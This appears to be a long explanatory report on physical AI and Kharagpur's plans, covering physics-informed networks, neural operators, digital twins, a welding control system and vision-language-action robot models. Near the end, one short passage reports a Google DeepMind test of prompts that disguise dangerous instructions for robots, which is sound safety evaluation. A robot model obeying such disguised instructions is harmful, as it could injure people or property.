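Sceptics can point to a lot of relabelling of existing work. India's National Mission on Interdisciplinary Cyber-Physical Systems has a budget of ₹3,660 crore and has set up 25 technology hubs, including Kharagpur's AI4ICPS. The government magazine Dream 2047 (2026) described the mission's subjects as intelligent systems, robotics, advanced manufacturing, smart mobility, data-driven technologies and autonomous platforms. Much of that would fit under the new school's name. S-VYASA, an Indian university, now uses a description of physical AI to promote its robotics and automation degree, but the topics it lists, such as machine vision, sensors and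 industrial automation, are familiar.

Even the government's enthusiasts are wary of the hype. Yadav and colleagues noted that Huang said in January 2025 that a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "just around the corner", and a year later said only that it was nearly here. They urged policymakers to separate real technical change from marketing.

They also made the best case that something has changed. Developers now train large models to produce movements as well as sentences. Robots can practise millions of times in simulation before they move a real joint. Motors and sensors have become much cheaper, largely thanks to the supply chain for electric cars. Yadav and colleagues called the science evolutionary and said the sharp break was in the economics.

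Learned models have also brought together subjects that universities used to teach separately. The Shanghai monograph describes a type of neural network that learned to predict the motion of fluids, rigid solids and soft materials. A mechanical engineer could use such a network as a fast simulator, and a roboticist could use it to test a robot's movement before the robot makes it. Twenty years ago, the two would probably have learned quite different tools.

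This reply is convincing about methods, but less so about subjects. Someone who can train a neural network still needs to know about friction to work on robot hands, and about fluid mechanics to work on blood flow. According to the Shanghai monograph, a wrong friction model built into a system as prior knowledge produces systematic errors. The sceptics are right that the name covers several old fields, and each of them still takes years to learn. A school could add something beyond a new name by getting people from those fields to work on the same problems.

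IIT Kharagpur already has projects in both strands. In January 2026 it held a meeting on AI modelling for materials, weather and climate, and the life sciences. It also plans to use a research kit built from retired da Vinci surgical robots, according to BioSpectrum India's *IIT Kharagpur partners with Intuitive Foundation*. The kit links digital models to a robot's movements. Researchers will study how surgeons remove gallbladders at a Kolkata hospital, then test simple automated steps on synthetic tissue and anatomical models. A project like this needs both strands, since a robot that cuts tissue benefits from a good model of how tissue stretches.

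### What depends on the definition

The definition affects hiring first. If the school follows Nvidia, it needs people in robot learning and control. If it concentrates on modelling, it needs specialists in fluid mechanics, numerical methods and the measurement of uncertainty. Miriyev and Kovac's approach would also require materials scientists and chemists. They wanted universities to hire staff whose main job is working across disciplines, and Miriyev added that such people need institutional backing because they take a career risk.

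There is a national argument for the approach that starts with bodies. Yadav and colleagues judged that India is strong in software but doesn't own the precision motors, gears, high-grade sensors and specialised chips that robots depend on, so the bodies of Indian robots are largely imported. Of these areas, Kharagpur's list includes only sensing.

Laboratories differ just as much. A modelling group can start with computers and a few test rigs to check its predictions against measurements. A robotics group has to buy machines and safety barriers before it can do much, and then keep the machines running. Even if the school spent its whole budget over five years, it would struggle to do both on a large scale.

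Students in either strand would need neural networks, statistics and some knowledge of sensors. Robotics students then need dynamics, control and real-time computing, while modelling students need differential equations and numerical methods for solving them. A four-year degree has room for a common core and one strand in depth, but probably not both strands.

Modelling would be easier for Kharagpur to start with, because the AI department has a climate group but no group that works mainly on robots. However, employers who learned the term "physical AI" from Nvidia would expect graduates in the field to have worked with robots.

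## Physics-informed machine learning and digital twins

Work in physics-informed machine learning and digital twins, two of the areas on Kharagpur's list, often starts from a differential equation, which gives the rate at which something changes. For example, a hot metal part in a cool room loses heat at a rate that depends on its current temperature. Solving the equation means finding the part's temperature at every moment.

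Engineers have solved such equations on computers for decades. An ordinary numerical solver divides space and time into small steps and calculates the values at each step from those nearby. Smaller steps usually give a more accurate answer but take longer. Neural networks built for the same job often perform worse than these solvers.

### How a physics-informed network works

*Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced the physics-informed neural network, or PINN. Most researchers cite the 2019 journal version. A PINN can learn from far fewer measurements than an ordinary network because its training also penalises answers that break a known physical law, such as the equation for heat flow.

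The network takes a time *t* and a position *x* and outputs a number, *u*(*t*, *x*), such as the temperature at that time and place. The program then uses automatic differentiation to calculate how quickly *u* changes with time and position. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, and the program combines these derivatives using the chain rule from calculus. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the calculation needs no grid.

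Next, the program puts these values into the governing equation, which Raissi and colleagues wrote as

∂*u*/∂*t* + *N*[*u*] = 0

Here ∂*u*/∂*t* is the rate of change over time and *N*[*u*] stands for all the other terms. The left side is zero everywhere for a correct solution, but an untrained network gives a nonzero value, *f*(*t*, *x*), called the residual. The program calculates the residual at many chosen times and places, known as collocation points.

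Training then shifts the network's adjustable numbers to reduce a single total, the loss:

Loss = *w*₁*D* + *w*₂*F* + *w*₃*B*

- *D* is the misfit to data, the average of (*u*(*tᵢ*, *xᵢ*) − *uᵢ*)² over the points where somebody has measured a value *uᵢ*.
- *F* is the misfit to the governing equation, the average of *f*(*t*, *x*)² over the collocation points.
- *B* is the misfit to the initial and boundary conditions, such as a known starting temperature or a wall that stays at 20°C. It is the average squared difference between the network's output and what those conditions require.
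- *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are weights that set how much each misfit counts. Raissi and colleagues simply added the terms, but many later researchers adjust the weights during training so that no term swamps the others.

Without any measurements, *D* drops out and the PINN works as an equation solver. With measurements, it can estimate what happens between the sensors.

Raissi and colleagues tested the idea on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens almost into a shock. They trained a network with 3,021 adjustable numbers on 100 values from the initial and boundary conditions and 10,000 collocation points, with no measurements from inside the region. After about a minute on one graphics chip, the solution had a relative error of 0.067%, meaning the overall size of its error divided by that of the exact solution.

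The results were erratic, though. With the same 100 values, the error was 6.6% with 2,000 collocation points and 27% with 4,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

### A small case by hand

The same method works on a problem small enough for pencil and paper. Let *u* be the amount of a chemical left in a tank, as a share of the starting amount, and suppose it decays according to

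d*u*/d*t* = −*u*, with *u*(0) = 1

The exact solution is *u* = *e*⁻ᵗ, so 0.368 of the chemical remains at *t* = 1. Now pretend that we don't know this. In place of a neural network, take a formula with only two adjustable numbers:

*u* = 1 + *at* + *bt*²

It gives *u*(0) = 1 whatever *a* and *b* are, so the starting condition already holds. The derivative is *a* + 2*bt*, and the residual, d*u*/d*t* + *u*, is

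*f*(*t*) = (1 + *a*) + (*a* + 2*b*)*t* + *bt*²

With two unknowns, we can make the residual zero at two collocation points. At *t* = 0 this requires 1 + *a* = 0, so *a* = −1. At *t* = 1 it requires 1 + 2*a* + 3*b* = 0, so *b* = 1/3. The formula then gives *u*(1) = 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 0.333, about 9% below the true value.

The answer is off because the equation holds only at the two ends. Halfway between them, the residual is −0.083. A PINN makes the average squared residual small over thousands of points instead of forcing it to zero at a few. Doing the same here over the whole interval from 0 to 1 gives *a* = −0.943 and *b* = 0.311, and the prediction becomes 0.368, which is correct to three decimal places. The formula is no more complicated than before, so the improvement comes entirely from checking the equation in more places.

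### When the built-in law is wrong

Suppose the chemical decays at a rate of 1.2 because the tank is warmer than the engineer thought. The true amount at *t* = 1 is then *e*⁻¹·², or 0.301. The careful solution is now 22% too high, and the crude one, 0.333, is 11% too high. More computing made the answer worse because it brought the model closer to the solution of the wrong equation. The engineer could detect this from the loss only if it included measurements.

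The remedy is to leave the rate unknown and fit it to data. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (Raissi and colleagues, 2017) does this with the coefficients of several equations. If the measured value at *t* = 1 is 0.301, the exact solution gives a rate of 1.20. The crude two-point method gives 1.07 from the same measurement, because the error in the formula carries over into the estimated rate. Estimating a physical coefficient this way therefore also requires an accurate solution.

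In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) studied the same problem in fluid flow. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict how fluid moves in a square box when a sliding lid drags it around, giving some networks the correct viscosity coefficient and others a wrong one. In one set of tests, errors of 5% to 100% in the coefficient changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%. The loss was between 0.0071 and 0.0089 for networks with a wrong coefficient and 0.0088 for those with the correct one, so a low loss did not show that the coefficient was right.

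For part of the training, the wrong networks could have a lower loss than the correct ones. The coefficient multiplies one of the terms in the equation, so a smaller coefficient shrinks that term's contribution to the misfit. Once McShannon and Dietrich trained the networks for longer with a better method, the correct ones had the lower loss.

They also proposed a check that needs no new data. It takes a finished network and finds the coefficient that fits the network's own output best. For the decay equation the formula is

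estimated rate = −(average of *u* × d*u*/d*t*) / (average of *u*²)

The careful solution above gives 0.997, so the check recovers the rate we built in, but it can't reveal that the real rate is 1.2. The check is useful when the documentation is right but someone entered an old value or mixed up the units. On Burgers' equation, it wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks and detected every error of 2% or more after a modest amount of training. With longer training, it detected two thirds of the 1% errors.

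### Why training fails, and what has improved

PINNs can also fail when the equation is right. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, chose problems with known exact solutions and made them gradually harder. One was convection, in which a wave moves along at a constant speed *β* without changing shape:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *β* ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

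The tests started from a simple sine wave and used a network with four layers of 50 units. They covered a wide range of training settings and averaged at least ten runs from different random starts. The network did well at low speeds, but for *β* above 10 its relative error was almost 100%, about as bad as predicting zero everywhere. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

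Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the same network could represent a good solution, so its size was not the problem. They blamed the equation term in the loss. Training reduces the loss in small steps, and this term makes the loss surface so uneven that the procedure gets stuck. Giving the term less weight made the surface smoother, but the solutions then no longer obeyed the equation.

Two changes to the training cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100 in the best cases. One was to start with a low speed and raise it in stages, and the other was to learn one short stretch of time before moving on to the next.

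Researchers still disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem was rounding, and that computers should store about 16 digits of each number instead of the usual 7. The title of *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting, which here would mean satisfying the equation at the collocation points but not between them, as the two-point decay solution did. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026) tested the proposed remedies under controlled conditions and rejected the idea that extra digits or a new network design is enough.

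The best recent evidence on what works comes from *PINNeval* by von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026). They pointed out that earlier comparisons often tested a new technique while leaving everything else at outdated defaults. They instead combined good choices for every part of the training and tested them on nine equations.

The biggest gain came from the procedure that adjusts the network. Simple training methods use mainly the slope of the loss. A quasi-Newton method also estimates how the slope changes, which allows much better steps. Raissi and colleagues had already used a version that saves memory by storing only the last few steps. The new study's version, SSBroyden2, stores a full table with one entry for every pair of adjustable numbers. A network with 20,000 adjustable numbers needs 400 million entries, so the method suits only fairly small networks.

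For one heat equation, adding this stage cut the error by a factor of about 17,000, with the network and numerical precision unchanged. Higher precision alone made no measurable difference, although the new stage needs it. The table compares the small network, trained in two stages, with a larger network of a recent design, trained in one stage.

| Equation | Error, larger network | Error, small network with the new stage | Training time |
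|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.026% | 0.00000125% | 49 minutes, down to 7 |
| Wave | 0.0028% | 0.000024% | 111 minutes, down to 5 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor (heavy fluid sinking through light) | 0.88% | 0.86% | 8.6 hours, down to 1.2 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | 4.5% | 0.73% | 18 hours, down to 1.2 |

PINNs have therefore become far more accurate on the easier equations and much faster on the hard ones. An error below 1% on a chaotic problem would be good enough for many engineering purposes. Some other refinements helped less than their inventors had hoped. Picking collocation points at random worked about as well as most of the elaborate selection schemes.

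None of the nine equations was Krishnapriyan's convection problem, and none was solved on a complicated shape, such as the inside of an engine. The study compared PINNs only with one another, so it does not show that they now beat ordinary solvers.

### Neural operators

A PINN normally solves one problem at a time. If the engineer changes the starting temperature or the shape of the heater, the network needs more training. A neural operator learns to solve a family of problems, so solving a new one takes only a single pass through the network.

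An ordinary function turns one number into another, while an operator turns one function into another. In the tank example, if the decay rate changes with temperature through the day, the input is the curve of that rate over time and the output is the curve of the chemical remaining. To train the operator, researchers usually run an ordinary solver on many different rate curves and collect the answers. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) describes this as standard supervised learning, the training from examples used for other neural networks. Researchers can also add the equation's residual to the loss, as in a PINN, and call the result a physics-informed neural operator.

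*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) introduced one of the best-known designs. Each layer breaks its input into waves of different frequencies, multiplies the strengths of the lower frequencies by learned numbers, and adds the waves back together. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, as layers in other neural networks do.

Waves help because each one stretches across the whole region, so a change at one end can affect the other end within a single layer. They also reduce computation. Linking every point on a grid directly to every other takes about *N*² operations for *N* points, but the fast Fourier transform needs only about *N* log *N*, or roughly 20 million instead of a trillion for a million points. The learned numbers belong to frequencies, not grid points, so the operator can also run on a finer grid than the one used in training. The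 design works best when the pattern repeats at the edges of the region, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review of both kinds of method.

DeepONet, another common design, has two networks. One takes the input function's values at a fixed set of points, and the other takes the location where the user wants an answer. The dot product of their outputs gives the prediction.

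A neural operator may be unreliable outside the range of its training examples. One trained only on rate curves between 0.8 and 1.2 may do badly at 2. Even new conditions at the region's boundary can make it fail. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) explains that new boundary conditions can amount to a different operator from the one the network learned.

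### When they beat an ordinary solver

Papers on these methods often report very large speed-ups. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory checked whether the speed comparisons behind these claims were fair. They searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with that of a standard solver.

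The review used two rules to judge whether a comparison was fair. The methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any ordinary solver gets faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. The standard method also had to be an efficient solver for the problem. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and only 14 seemed fair. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

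McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better ordinary solvers. The ordinary solver won in seven of them. Four of the ten show how much the results changed:

| Method | Original result | Result against a better solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, convection along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
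| Learned solver for flow on a coarse grid | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The original comparison for the Fourier operator used a solver on a 64 × 64 grid. McGreivy and Hakim used a different kind of solver on a 7 × 7 grid. The operator was still faster, but by far less than a thousand times.

McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of this count because researchers already knew that PINNs were far slower than standard methods at simply solving an equation. They separately checked 60 randomly chosen PINN papers on fluids, and only 7 mentioned anywhere how the method's speed compared with a standard solver's. Among the papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 80% said so in the abstract. That gap is hard to explain without some reluctance to publish bad news, although McGreivy and Hakim said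 they had evidence of this, not proof.

The study covers only fluids, and it leaves out weather and climate, solid materials, and equations with very many dimensions. The repeated tests were mostly on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes, where ordinary solvers work best, so results might differ for complicated three-dimensional problems. The papers are also at least three years old, and the methods have improved since. Still, 79% is too high to accept older speed-up claims in this field without checking them.

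McGreivy and Hakim put some of the blame on machine-learning researchers who don't know enough about the fields they work in, and advised them to collaborate with experts. Kharagpur's plan to put its AI department in a school with engineers and physicists could help, if the engineers have a say in which solver the AI is compared against.

Even with a fairly measured speed-up, an operator saves time overall only if it is used often enough to make up for the time spent preparing it. Suppose a team runs 1,000 accurate simulations of an hour each to produce training examples, then trains the operator for 200 hours. If each use replaces an hour-long simulation, the operator makes up those 1,200 hours after about 1,200 uses. But an ordinary solver on a coarser grid might match the operator's accuracy in one minute. If the operator is seven times as fast as that solver, it saves only about 51 seconds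 per use and needs about 84,000 uses to make up the same time.

Neural operators therefore make sense for solving very similar problems a huge number of times, for example to test thousands of designs or control a machine in real time. An ordinary solver is better for a few runs, or when the problems differ a lot.

*NOWS* (2025) combines a neural operator with an iterative solver. The operator provides the starting guess, and the solver improves it step by step until the error is small enough. A bad guess makes the solver take longer but doesn't make the final answer less accurate.

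PINNs are attractive for a narrower set of problems, where there are a few measurements and something is unknown, like the decay rate in the tank. McGreivy and Hakim accept that PINNs have had some success with such problems, but cite evidence that grid-based methods do at least as well. PINNs are often easier to set up, though, since the same program handles the equation, the data and the unknown coefficient. For a university group with a new problem, ease of setup may matter more than speed.

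### What makes a model a digital twin

A digital twin differs from other models because information flows both ways between it and its object. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (National Academies, 2024), which gives the standard American definition, calls this two-way interaction central. Under that definition, the model must imitate the object's structure and behaviour, be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", make predictions, and inform decisions.

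An ordinary simulation lacks this link. An engineer can simulate a bridge that nobody has built, and the simulation will not change when a real bridge starts to rust. The simulators used to train robots usually lack the link too. A control-room screen showing live sensor readings has a link in one direction but does not make predictions.

A simulation of the tank with a decay rate of 1 predicts that 0.368 of the chemical will remain at *t* = 1. Suppose the operator must add more before the level falls below 0.32. According to the simulation, the operator doesn't need to add any yet.

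A digital twin of the tank takes a reading of 0.549 at *t* = 0.5, where the simulation predicted 0.607. It recalculates the rate as −ln(0.549)/0.5 = 1.2 and predicts 0.301 at *t* = 1. The operator adds more chemical, and the next reading shows the change in level. The twin uses the same equation as the simulation, but it guides the operator better because it corrects the rate for this particular tank.

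The twin also depends on the sensor. If the meter reads 10% low, at 0.494, the estimated rate becomes 1.41 and the twin predicts 0.244. The operator would then add chemical too early or add too much. A twin therefore needs an estimate of the uncertainty in its readings and should not completely change its model after a single reading.

A PINN can be the model inside a digital twin because it can fit an unknown coefficient to new data. McShannon and Dietrich mention such a twin, which predicts faults in hydraulic systems. A twin can also work without any physics equations, as a good example from Kharagpur does.

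### Kharagpur's welding system

In 2020 Debasish Mishra, Abhinav Gupta and colleagues from the institute, the Birla Institute of Technology and Tata Consultancy Services published *Real time monitoring and control of friction stir welding process*, which describes a system that monitors a weld and corrects it while the machine is still working. They presented it as an example of "Industry 4.0", a term for factories run with sensors, networks and data. The system has most of the necessary parts of a digital twin, though they didn't call it one.

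In friction stir welding, a spinning tool presses into the joint between two sheets of metal. Friction softens the metal without melting it, and the tool stirs the two sides together as it moves along. If the tool makes too little heat, it leaves holes in the joint. During a weld on Kharagpur's machine, a computer can change how fast the tool spins and how fast it travels.

The team first made 42 welds in aluminium sheets 3 mm thick, using different combinations of the two speeds, and pulled samples apart to measure their strength. The strongest weld withstood 249 megapascals (MPa), a measure of force per unit area, and the weakest withstood 149. The original metal withstood 270. The team then trained two neural networks on these results and the sensor readings from each weld.

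When the system is running, it repeats a cycle:

1. **Measuring.** Sensors record the force on the tool, its torque and the power it uses, ten times a second. The readings go to the institute's cloud computers in batches of 64.
2. **Updating.** A program picks out the rapid fluctuations in each signal, which tend to be larger when the weld is defective. It reduces each batch to 105 numbers, 35 for each sensor.
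3. **Predicting.** The first network uses these numbers to estimate the strength of the joint.
4. **Deciding.** The program compares the estimate with a target. If the estimate is too low, the second network calculates new speeds and the cloud sends them to the machine.

The readings travel to the cloud at eight per second, so a batch takes about eight seconds. A tool moving at 150 mm a minute covers 20 mm in that time. The sheets were only 100 mm long, so a sizeable part of the joint could be defective before the first correction. The delay would matter less on a long seam, such as one on the side of a ship.

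Mishra and colleagues tested the system by starting two welds with settings known to cause defects. The target was 210 MPa. In both welds, the first stretch was rough and full of holes, and the surface improved after the system changed the speeds. When the team cut up the welds and measured them, the strength predictions were off by an average of 4.4% in one and 4.5% in the other.

Using three sensors worked better than using one. With only one at a time, the error ranged from 1.4% to 14.4%, and all the samples the team tested were weaker than the target, at 177 to 195 MPa. A single sensor could also fail, leaving the system with no other source of data.

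A third weld went less well. The team used settings that were already good and set a target strength of 240 MPa, but near the end the network estimated the strength at 208 MPa and the system changed the speeds unnecessarily. Mishra and colleagues attributed this to normal prediction error and replaced the target with a band of 230 to 240 MPa. The next weld went better, but 208 MPa is also below the band, so the band alone would not have prevented the mistake. A few more welds at the same settings would have shown how often this mistake happens.

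In the published tests, which used one machine and one type of aluminium, the system improved two bad welds before they were finished and predicted strength to within about 5% on average. KGP Chronicle's *Stepping up Industry 4.0 Manufacturing*, the institute's own account, also said that the technology would reduce rejected parts and production costs, but neither source gives figures for these reductions. The institute and Tata Consultancy Services have jointly patented the system.

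Whether it counts as a digital twin depends on how strictly one reads "updated". The estimate of the weld's strength changes with every batch, but the networks stay the same. If the tool wears, its signals may drift from those in the 42 training welds, and the system cannot adjust. It also has no model of heat or metal flow, so there is little reason to trust it with a different alloy or a thicker sheet. Physics-informed methods might help with both problems. A model could include the equation for heat flow and treat the tool's friction as an unknown coefficient, re-estimated during each weld.

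Kharagpur has the people to try this. Several members of the same team wrote *Digital Twin* (Pal, Mishra and colleagues), a book on manufacturing that covers the sensors such systems need. Industry is also moving in this direction. A technical report from ISO (2026), the international standards body, applies digital twins to robots that weld thick steel structures in many layers, for ships and heavy machinery. Each layer affects the ones beneath it, so a twin has to track the whole joint over many passes, whereas the Kharagpur system only had to judge the last few seconds of a single pass.

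## Robots and autonomous systems that learn

Kharagpur's welding system works in a loop, as does every robot or driverless car that responds to its surroundings. The machine senses its surroundings, estimates their state, plans what to do, acts, and senses again to check the result. Engineers used to write almost all of these steps by hand. Machines now learn many of them from examples, which lets one robot do hundreds of jobs, though it still fails at some of them quite often.

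### From hand-written steps to learned ones

In a traditional system for a robot that clears mugs from a table, engineers write a separate program for each step. One program finds the mug in the camera image by matching it with a stored shape, and another works out its exact position. A planner then calculates a path for the arm around any obstacles, and a controller turns the motors.

Estimating the state is a step of its own because sensors disagree. Suppose a mobile robot's wheels suggest that it is 4.0 metres from a wall, with a typical error of 0.2 metres, while its laser suggests 4.3 metres, with a typical error of 0.1. A standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the laser counts four times as much:

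(1 × 4.0 + 4 × 4.3) / 5 = 4.24 metres

If the two errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.09 metres, slightly better than the laser alone.

Engineers can check each of these programs separately, but the system copes badly with anything they didn't foresee, such as a glass mug the camera can hardly see. Learned models have taken over the steps one by one. In March 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a version of its Gemini model that could handle perception, state estimation and planning, and that roboticists could connect to their existing controllers. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced two learned models that work together. One plans the task and estimates its progress, and the other moves the robot.

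The lowest level of control is often still hand-written. In the robots that the American company Physical Intelligence uses in its research, a neural network chooses a target position for each joint. A simple formula then drives the motor, pushing harder the further the joint is from its target and braking more the faster the joint moves.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a spoon before it has any data from a robot. They then train it on recordings of robots at work.

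One of the best-documented examples is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, described in April. It has about five billion adjustable numbers, and its inputs are:

- up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, with frames from the past few seconds;
- the positions of the robot's joints;
- the overall task ("clean the kitchen") and the immediate step ("open the fridge door");
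- labels for the speed and quality of the work;
- sometimes, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

The VLA outputs a "chunk" of 50 commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk based on fresh images, which happens two or three times a second. Model predictive control recalculates in much the same way, but a VLA has no explicit model of the machine that it could use to reject commands that would break a limit.

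Developers represent movements in two main ways. The first borrows from language models, which produce text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of one. A VLA can divide the range of each joint into, say, 256 intervals and predict an interval's number as a token. Two six-joint arms with grippers need 14 numbers per command, so at 50 commands a second, each second of movement would take 700 tokens, which are slow to generate. Researchers therefore design tokenizers that encode movement in fewer tokens. *ActionCodec2* (2026) presents a recent one.

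The second way is flow matching, which produces all the numbers in a chunk together. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement *A* with random noise *ε* and trains the network to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To move the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in a few small steps. For example, if the right angle for a joint is 30° and the random start is −10°, a perfect network would close the 40° gap in five steps of 8°.

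Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose half the human demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right. A network that simply minimised its average error would go down the middle and hit the vase. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left path and others to the right. π0.7 uses tokens to train the part of the network that handles images and text, and flow matching to produce the movements.

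### Learning from people, mistakes and rewards

Most training data for VLAs comes from people who steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, given the images. This is the policy formula from Xiang and colleagues, applied to a chunk of actions instead of a single one.

Collecting such data takes a lot of work. *ActionCodec2* cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements. Recording that much by remote control, with one operator per robot, would take 50 people a year of full-time work. Video of people takes less work to collect. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. But video doesn't record how hard the person gripped, and human hands don't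 work like robot grippers.

Demonstrations also vary in quality, and a robot that copies clumsy ones will be clumsy too. Developers used to throw away the bad recordings, but Ai and colleagues kept and labelled them. People scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and the program added the time taken. At run time, the instructions to π0.7 always specify quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

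The team tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They sorted the recordings by quality and speed and trained eight networks from scratch, with and without the labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. With labels, the robot kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without them, extra data could make it worse. For a laboratory with a small budget, this suggests that failed attempts are worth keeping if someone labels them properly.

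A robot that only copies people is unlikely to become faster or more precise than they are. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve by attempting a task many times and receiving a score for each attempt, such as 1 for a folded shirt and 0 for a failure. A second network often learns to estimate the chance of success at each moment. Training makes a movement more likely if the estimate rises after it, for example from 60% to 75%, and less likely if the estimate falls. But real attempts are slow, somebody has to reset the scene, and the robot can break things.

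Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist models to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. It then added recordings of these specialists at work to the training data for π0.7, a single general model. π0.7 matched the specialists on all of these tasks, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. When the team left out all recordings of robots working autonomously, performance fell, especially the number of successes per hour.

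### What the leading systems can do

Robots do best at tasks that appeared in their training. Ai and colleagues reported success rates often above 90% for these tasks, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or for a known task on a robot that had never done it.

Researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, it received three to six instructions in a row, for tasks such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. It followed far more of the instructions correctly than its developer's two previous models did. It could also follow instructions that went against its training, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin.

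In one test, a robot folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its training data included laundry folding only by smaller, lighter arms. For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the robot 80%. The robot used a different grip from the one people had used with the small arms, and it suited the large arms better.

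The robot still failed at longer unfamiliar tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. It could do each step when a person talked it through the job ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"), and the team then used these spoken instructions to train a planner that replaced the person. Ai and colleagues warned that nobody can be sure which tasks are new to a model with such a large and varied training set.

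Google DeepMind's robots have improved quickly in 2026. In July the company released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body rather than mainly its upper half, The Star reported in *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). In the company's own tests, the robot could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the threads have to line up first.

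Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a success rate that goes from 40% to 80% counts as a 100% rise. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported larger gains on some individual tasks, such as closing a toolbox lid, where success went from 0% to 93%.

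| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick things up from a table | Gemini Robotics 2 | 68.4% |
| Pick things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 45.7% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Close a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
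| Sort car parts at Mercedes-Benz | Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a planning model | 96% |
| Fold a shirt with unfamiliar arms | π0.7 | 80% |

The robots and test conditions differ, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. Even within Google DeepMind, the July model completed a dustpan task 32% of the time, while the older model in the November comparison scored 0% at sweeping. The two tests presumably used different hands or set-ups.

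The Mercedes-Benz trial is the closest to real work. On production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. The number of attempts strongly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%, while 960 out of 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%.

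A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language can also follow harmful ones. Google DeepMind released a test with hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as normal ones. The company's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier robot-planning model. 凤凰网科技 noted that the 99.5% score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5.

### Practising in simulation

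Robots usually practice in simulation because practice in the real world is slow and risky. A computer can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time, and a simulated fall damages nothing. This works well for walking but less well for handling objects, which depends on the fine details of contact.

A skill can fail on the real machine because the simulator is slightly wrong about friction, the weight of a part, the delay in a motor or the look of a shiny surface. Suppose a robot learns to push a block so that it slides to a mark. A block that leaves the gripper at speed *v* slides a distance of

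*v*² / (2*μg*)

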